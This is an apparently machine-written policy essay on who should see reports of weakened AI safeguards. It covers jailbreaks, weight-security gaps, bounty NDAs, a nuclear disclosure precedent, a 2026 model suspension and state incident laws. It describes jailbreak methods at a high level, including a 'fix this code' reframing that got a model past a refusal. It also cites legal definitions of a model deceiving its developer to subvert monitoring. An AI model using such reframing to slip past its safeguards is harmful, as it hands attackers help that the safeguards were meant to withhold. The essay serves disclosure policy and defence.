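# Who should see reports of weakened AI safeguards? Confidentiality and the nuclear safeguards-information precedent

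## What is a degraded AI safeguard, and why is a report about one sensitive?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, can help users do dangerous work in biology, chemistry or computer intrusion. Their developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm. Developers, outside researchers and government testers keep finding weaknesses in these safeguards, and each time someone has to decide who may read a report about the weakness. Customers, legislators and competing developers all have reasons to want the report, and so does anyone who hopes to exploit the weakness before the developer fixes it.

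Regulators of civilian nuclear power have long faced the same conflict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and holders of nuclear material, publishes reports on safety events but withholds the details of security weaknesses. Whether AI developers and lawmakers can borrow from that practice depends on what AI safeguards are and what a report about a failing one contains.

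### What protects a frontier model

An AI model's first safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Training on large amounts of text gives a model broad abilities but doesn't teach it to refuse, so developers train it further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes the usual method. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies, including refusals. They also have people or other AI systems compare replies, and they reward the model for the preferred ones. This changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove the information it has learned. The Forum acknowledges that adversarial wording can get around the refusals, and that someone who can retrain the model may undo them with a few dozen harmful examples.

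For this reason, developers add classifiers, which are AI systems that run beside the model, read requests and replies, and block those they score as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, which judges each reply in the context of the whole conversation. The system used a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, spent more than 1,700 hours on this one. No attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

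Developers can also use account controls, such as verifying who their users are, reserving some abilities for users they trust, and ending a session or closing an account when the classifiers raise an alarm. They usually combine account controls with other safeguards because an attack that defeats one layer may still fail at another. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, lists refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement as safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.

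All of this stands between a user and a model that runs on the developer's machines. It does nothing against a person who has the model itself. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and whoever copies the weights can run the model elsewhere with no classifier and no account, then retrain the refusals away. Developers therefore also guard the files: they limit which employees and programs can reach the weights, and they watch those that do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found weight security in 11 developers' safety policies and safeguards on deployed models in 12. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They have no theft to fear, but they also give up most control over how people use the model.)

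### When a safeguard counts as degraded

A degraded AI safeguard is any protective measure on an AI system that someone knows to work less well than it should, whether or not harm has followed. One example is a weight-security gap, which is a flaw in the measures that keep people from stealing or altering a model's weights. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, so a working jailbreak is evidence of a degraded safeguard. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, so its user doesn't need a new method for each one.

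"Less well than it should" needs a standard for comparison, since no safeguard works perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international group of experts, finds that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. If any successful jailbreak made a safeguard degraded, every frontier model on the market would have degraded safeguards and the term would be useless.

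A better yardstick is what the developer has claimed. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a model, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The wording of the claim therefore matters. Suppose a developer rested its case on a test like Perez and Sharma's, and a new attack drew full answers to five of the eight questions. The claim "no attack succeeded on all eight" would still be true, though most readers would want to know about the attack. The developer would have to report it if the claim also covered partial success.

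Ortega's definition does not mention injury, and he defends this by pointing to aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, where reporting rules also cover near misses and early signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues note that some forms of AI misuse are hard to detect, so a developer that waits for visible harm may respond long after the harm occurs. Attackers are also looking for the same flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Governments already act on weaknesses alone. By the same account, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026 because of an alleged jailbreak that was narrow, not universal, and concerned cyberattacks. The argument is even stronger for stolen weights, because a developer can repair a classifier but cannot recover every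 copy of a stolen model.

### Two invented reports, field by field

Two invented reports illustrate the conflict. Report J describes a universal jailbreak for dangerous biology questions. A researcher finds the jailbreak on day 0, and the developer partly fixes it on day 20. Report W describes an access-control gap in the system that stores a model's weights. The developer finds the gap on day 0 and closes it on day 5. Both reports have the same seven fields.

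| Field | Report J | Report W | What an attacker gains | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A universal jailbreak defeats the biology safeguards | People who should not reach the stored weights could do so | A reason to look | Everyone |
| Date | Found on day 0 | Found on day 0 | Little | Legislators and regulators, who can time the repair |
| System affected | The developer's main public model | The store that holds the model's weights | A target | Users of the model |
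| Severity | High: it works on many dangerous questions | High: nobody can recall a stolen copy | A sense of which flaw repays effort | Users, legislators, regulators |
| How it works | The method | The route to the files | Most of what an attack needs | Rival developers with the same flaw |
| State of the fix | Partly fixed on day 20 | Closed on day 5 | Whether an attempt can still succeed | Users, legislators, regulators |
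| Compensatory measures | Tighter limits on who may ask advanced biology questions | Fewer staff accounts and closer monitoring until day 5 | A view of the remaining defences, if the entry is detailed | Users and regulators |

The explanation of how the weakness works is the most dangerous entry, but it is not equally dangerous in both reports. Anyone with an account could try the method in Report J within minutes. The route in Report W would help only someone who already had some access to the developer's systems, though that person could gain more. From day 5, the route in Report W no longer works at that developer, but a competitor that stores its weights in the same way remains exposed until somebody tells it. The method in Report J remains partly useful to attackers after day 20 because the fix is partial.

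Partial fixes are likely to be common with jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers can keep patching new weaknesses, but that an overcorrected model starts refusing legitimate requests, such as medical questions. A developer may therefore deliberately leave a repair incomplete. Reporting that a weakness is "partly fixed" would warn a company that has built a laboratory assistant on the model to keep its own screening in place, but it would also encourage attackers.

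How much people learn from hearing only that a weakness exists depends on what they already assume. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. An attacker who reads that one more exists learns very little. News of an open gap in a particular company's weight storage reveals more because outsiders have no general reason to assume one, and it could direct a capable intruder to that company while the gap is still open.

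A detailed severity assessment can itself help an attacker. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum issued a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which was still open for comment when Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* described it. The scale gives each jailbreak a mark from zero to three on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. The marks combine into one rating from low to critical. A scheme that Anthropic proposed earlier in the year uses much the same measures. SecurityBrief UK explains that its discoverability mark distinguishes between techniques that are already public, those that ordinary testing would find and those that take specialist work to find. Users need only the combined rating. An attacker could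 use the separate marks to estimate how long a jailbreak is likely to take to find, so a developer could reasonably publish only the combined rating.

### Who wants the report, and in what form

The developer responsible needs all seven fields before anyone else. A rival developer needs to know how the weakness works and what fixed it, because some jailbreaks also work on other companies' models. Users, including businesses that build products on the model, need to know whether their system is affected, how badly, and what to do in the meantime. A regulator needs the whole report to check the developer's account. Independent researchers need the method to test whether the fix holds.

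Legislators and the wider public want to know how often safeguards fail, how seriously, and how fast companies repair them, preferably across all companies. They have little use for the attack method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited access to information on how developers test their systems and how well different safeguards work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want policymakers, users and the public to be told that a jailbreak exists "when it is safe to do so", and they consider it unsafe to publish a powerful one openly until the developer has patched it.

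Whoever controls a report can limit when it is published, what it includes or who can read it. Delayed disclosure, usually called an embargo, means publishing the report after a fix or a set period. Redacted disclosure means publishing promptly but leaving out the details useful to attackers. Regulator-only disclosure means giving the full report to a public authority without telling the public anything about the individual case.

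Redaction can remove information that customers need. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published a covert test of four leading chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that every chatbot refused at first, but produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours once investigators had worked around its safeguards. The GAO named the four products but withheld its prompts, and it labelled the results A to D so that readers could not match a plan to a company. The results were enough for the senator who had requested the test to promise an early hearing, but customers could not tell how the product they used had performed. In terms of the seven fields, the GAO withheld both the method and the link to the system affected, although only the method would have shown an attacker what to type.

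### Safety and security at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC instead distinguishes safety from security. Safety concerns accidents, such as a backup pump that will not start, a cracked pipe or an operator's mistake. Security concerns deliberate attack. The NRC's *Nuclear Security and Safeguards* uses "safeguards and security" for programmes that guard against theft and sabotage, so a nuclear "safeguard" is narrower than an AI safeguard. The difference between accidents and attacks matters for publication because news of an unwatched stretch of fence may attract an intruder, while news of a faulty pump does not make the pump more likely to fail. US law has a special category for security, Safeguards Information, which the NRC's *Safeguards information (SGI)* describes as sensitive but unclassified information about the physical protection of reactors, spent fuel shipments and other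 nuclear material.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It concluded that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Such comparisons are common, though critics often reject them because the two fields differ so much. One difference that matters here is the meaning of "safety". Bengio and colleagues consider an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They use "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code.

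Report W is therefore a security matter by both AI developers' and the NRC's definitions. An AI developer would file Report J, which describes a jailbreak, under safety, but the NRC's distinction would put it under security because the weakness does harm only when a person sets out to exploit it. A lawmaker who copied the nuclear rule's wording would publish Report J, even though the reasons behind the rule support withholding the details. Some failures fit neither category clearly. If a faulty software update switches off a classifier for a week, the cause is an accident of the kind that the NRC reports openly, but during that week the failure is as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

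## What happens now when someone finds a weakness in an AI safeguard?

What happens to a finding depends mainly on who makes it and whose model it concerns. A developer that finds a gap in its own weight storage, as in Report W, can usually close it before any outsider knows. An outsider who finds a jailbreak, as in Report J, needs a developer that will accept the report. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what such outsiders encounter. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better terms for that work, but the developers' published rules support much of their account.

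### Which developers accept a jailbreak report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for flaws they find, and both use dangerous biology questions as the test. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. The programmes that exist cover ordinary computer-security problems, such as theft of company data or a way into other people's accounts. Some companies would therefore have a recognised place for a stranger to report the gap in Report W, but would turn away the finder of Report J.

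Google says it doesn't consider a disclosure programme the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and the other is a form for content that breaks the law in the user's country. Neither lets the user explain a method that works across many questions, and neither comes with a promise that anyone will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions have some merit, since a developer may block a known technique quickly and still need years to make its models resistant to the next one. But even if a developer can't promise a quick fix, that is a weak reason to refuse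 the report.

SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, and someone may have read this one and fixed the flaw without telling him. But without a way to find out whether it had been fixed, he couldn't judge when it would be safe to publish the method.

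Researchers with more contacts at AI developers fare somewhat better. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. He reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

### What the bounty programmes forbid

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeats its classifiers. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get the list of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the classifiers running. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or any details of the safeguards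 or models they tested. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

OpenAI's terms are similar. The NDA for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. The programme asked for a single prompt that would make the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without setting off its moderation system. OpenAI (2026) later raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and extended the programme to GPT-5.6.

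Software security has a different tradition, called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this embargo used to last a few months, and researchers could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. Anthropic still follows something close to this for ordinary software flaws. In its policy on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) encourages them to work with other AI companies too. For a biology jailbreak, however, Anthropic's NDA requires the researcher to stay silent unless Anthropic agrees otherwise.

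An NDA of this kind covers all seven fields in Report J, including those that would help an attacker very little. Even if the developer had fixed the jailbreak completely, the researcher couldn't tell a legislator that it had existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The first developer could pass on the warning, since Anthropic's terms let it share what it receives, but the company, not the finder, would decide whether to do so.

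Developers also decide how serious each finding is. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal grading rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers can't see the standard they have to meet, and that a finding one developer puts in its top category may hardly interest another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate findings as less serious. This doesn't prove that they do, and outsiders can't check without the submissions and grades, which the NDAs prevent participants from sharing.

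### The case for keeping quiet

The developers' strongest reason for confidentiality is that publishing a jailbreak that still works is dangerous, and their critics accept this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be free to notify governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. When a fix is only partial, as in Report J, a developer has grounds for protecting the method for longer, but it would find it harder to justify keeping the date and severity secret.

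A paid programme also gives someone who finds a weakness an alternative to selling it. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may offer a jailbreak on a black market. It describes its bounty partly as a central, legitimate place for reports. Restrictive terms can undermine that purpose because some capable researchers refuse to sign them. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 programme, one user of the technology forum Hacker News wrote that the work was squarely in their field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Some jailbreakers post their findings on X instead.

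Legal liability may matter too, although no developer gives it as a reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because plaintiffs could later use the record to prove negligence. A company with that worry would do better to leave a report unanswered than to acknowledge it. Understaffing and fear of liability explain silence equally well, and nothing in the SpaceXAI case favors either explanation.

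### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 went to the US government as well as to Anthropic, its developer, and the government took the model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

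Several outside teams attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) and private organisations, which together with Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on the work. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that narrower ones remained possible on every model in the industry. It didn't describe the techniques the testers tried, so readers got no instructions for an attack, but the results came from the company whose product was being tested.

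Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it produced the repairs. A model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in someone else's software.

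Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, though Kahn says it is unclear when the two companies first discussed it. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

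The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented for AI models. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable or Mythos. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

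Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning. Just Security observed at the time that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The public pieced the case together from other accounts.

| Date in June 2026 | What the public could learn | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks | Anthropic, at the launch |
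| 12 | The government had acted, apparently over a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to fix flaws in code | Anthropic |
| 13 | Amazon had supplied the report | Unnamed sources quoted by Axios |
| 15 | The exact wording of the request | Moussouris, as Kahn reported |
| 16 | The text of the order | Bloomberg, according to Harvard Law Review |
| 30 | In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw; a new classifier now blocked the technique | Anthropic |

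Officials said little under their own names while the order stood. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment when Bloomberg obtained the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release, in a post quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Amazon acknowledged that governments consult it about security risks and said it doesn't share the details.

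On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but doesn't explain it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable back the next day. His announcement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't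 require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagreed first about the danger. Axios's sources said Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. When it later tested this claim, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including much weaker ones, reproduced the one piece of code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June hadn't mentioned that code.

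Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that defenders needed the model and that its capabilities were not unique. The public evidence therefore favours the view that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But that evidence is limited, because Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and ran the comparison tests itself, and the government hasn't published the evidence it acted on.

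The sides also disagree about how Anthropic handled the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if that were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that the choice of Moussouris also inflamed tensions, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

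People also disagreed about whether anyone could fix the weakness. Moussouris wrote that nobody could do so meaningfully and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is part of the decline in usefulness that Moussouris had predicted.

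The suspension happened to make disclosure safer. Moussouris's account of the technique appeared while Fable was switched off, so nobody could try it on that model, and the new classifier was in place by the time Fable came back. The suspension worked as a compensatory measure, a temporary protection until the repair was ready, though it was very disruptive for customers. It also made the finding impossible to keep secret. The government could receive Amazon's report in private, but it couldn't withdraw a widely used product without people asking why.

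### A severity scale and a more open channel

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

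A reviewer scores the jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The Frontier Model Forum's later draft uses much the same measures. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, because no fix is available soon or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

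Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated highly if it let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, Amazon's technique would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. An official who believed Fable had revealed something unique would score the capability gain differently and could rate the technique several levels higher. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have seen where they differed.

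A jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the same jailbreak can be rated more severe on the day its finder publishes it. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but it also gives a developer an argument against publication in every case. The scale also doesn't specify who assigns the scores, and the rule against lowering a score offers little protection if the developer assigns the marks that produce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want independent experts to hear appeals and developers to publish figures on how often they override those experts.

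Anthropic also opened a new reporting channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the biology programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show a credible process after the suspension. The subject matter may also explain part of the contrast. As Anthropic points out, people who defend software routinely need to know about its flaws, and the software security community has long favoured publication. A method for extracting weapons instructions has far fewer legitimate users. This could justify a longer embargo for biology jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't mention one that the developer has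 fixed.

Anthropic also promised to notify the appropriate government officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, to let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that a presidential order created on 2 June. These are voluntary promises by one company, and none commits it to tell customers or the public that someone has found a jailbreak.

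### Sharing between developers

A rival developer with the same weakness has its own source of warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks
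- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including information on who might attempt it
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Both invented reports would qualify. The recipients are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as strengthening their own safeguards or testing their models. The list does not include SpaceXAI, governments, independent researchers or the businesses that build products on these models, although the Forum is exploring how to share information with government partners and wants to add other frontier developers.

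The Forum describes its first year as promising and credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It doesn't give the number of reports, an example of a fix, or the time between a warning and a fix, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish that information. Amazon and Anthropic were both members when Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions the agreement when describing how the report was passed on.

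The Forum says that the narrow scope makes sharing more useful because it brings together the teams that build defences against these particular risks. It describes sharing among the six members as a first step. It argues that companies will withhold information if they fear that sharing it could bring a penalty or help a competitor. It therefore opposes any design in which sharing a weakness automatically triggers a legal duty to report it, and it considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early warning signs. The argument is plausible, since a company's lawyers would ask about such a duty. However, without that duty, the six companies could share a jailbreak that has not yet caused harm without anyone outside them learning of it.

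FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other US universities released in July 2026, offers a reporting route that no AI developer controls. It sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone, arranges fixes with all the affected vendors, and helps set an embargo that ends with a published advisory. No single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely. The finder of Report J could make one submission instead of searching for a contact at each company. However, FLARE-AI is at an early stage and can't compel developers to respond, so a company that ignores a researcher's email could also ignore a message from CERT/CC.

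## Do current AI laws require such reports, and who may read them?

Every reporting channel described so far depends on a developer's willingness to listen. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain events to the state. These laws probably wouldn't require a developer to report either of the invented cases, because they mainly require reports after people have been harmed. The public has no right to read the reports that developers must send.

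### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
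- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

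New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lists the same four kinds of incident in its definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, lists them too. California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives the same date for Illinois.

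Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and lawmakers chose that limit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's original bill, in the New York State Senate's records, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement text that the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as closer to California's law.

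### Why Reports J and W fall outside

In Report J, a researcher tricked the model with a universal jailbreak. The model didn't deceive its developer and nobody was harmed, so the case fits none of the four kinds, no matter how many dangerous questions the jailbreak unlocks.

Report W is even further from the threshold, because it describes a gap that somebody could have used to reach the weights, with no sign that anyone did. Even if an intruder had copied the weights through that gap, the developer would have to report the theft only if it resulted in death or injury. The loss of a valuable model wouldn't qualify under the second heading either, because that heading requires the model itself to do one of the three listed things, and SB 53 doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. A developer could therefore have its most dangerous model stolen and owe the state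 no incident report until somebody was hurt, and by then the injury might be hard to trace to the stolen copy.

All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so the risk that someone will soon use a dangerous jailbreak does not by itself make the jailbreak reportable.

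Other parts of SB 53 come closer to covering degraded safeguards. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The gap in Report W might put a developer in breach of its own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the developer would have no duty to tell anyone. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The developer in Report J could lawfully say nothing about the jailbreak, but it would take a legal risk if it assured customers that its biology safeguards were sound.

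An employee could report a danger even if the company did not. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but no incident has to have occurred. Their reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

### What a developer must send

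The reporting rules differ more than the definitions do. The table draws on SB 53, SB 315 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
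| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to believe so reasonably |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Same | The first three items; the state's reporting form must also ask about internal use |
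| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies passed to other agencies | Exempt |
| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

These reports are short. If a developer did have to file one about a jailbreak, it would not have to describe the method, the progress of the repair or any compensatory measures, though it could explain the method in the short statement. The confidentiality rule therefore protects a document that need not contain much that would help an attacker. The rule may still be useful, because a developer that expects confidentiality can volunteer details it would otherwise leave out.

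New York could ask for more without a new statute. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information from after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power over incident reports. It may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own.

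Members of the public can also report incidents, through a mechanism that each state must set up, so the researcher in Report J could submit the jailbreak even though the developer need not. But officials only "may" review reports from the public, while they must review those from developers. The form also includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which the researcher could not answer well.

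### Who may read the report

California's Public Records Act lets people request documents that state agencies hold. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from it, reasoning that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so it applies even years after the developer fixes the flaw. It only removes the public's right to demand the report, so a developer may still publish its own account.

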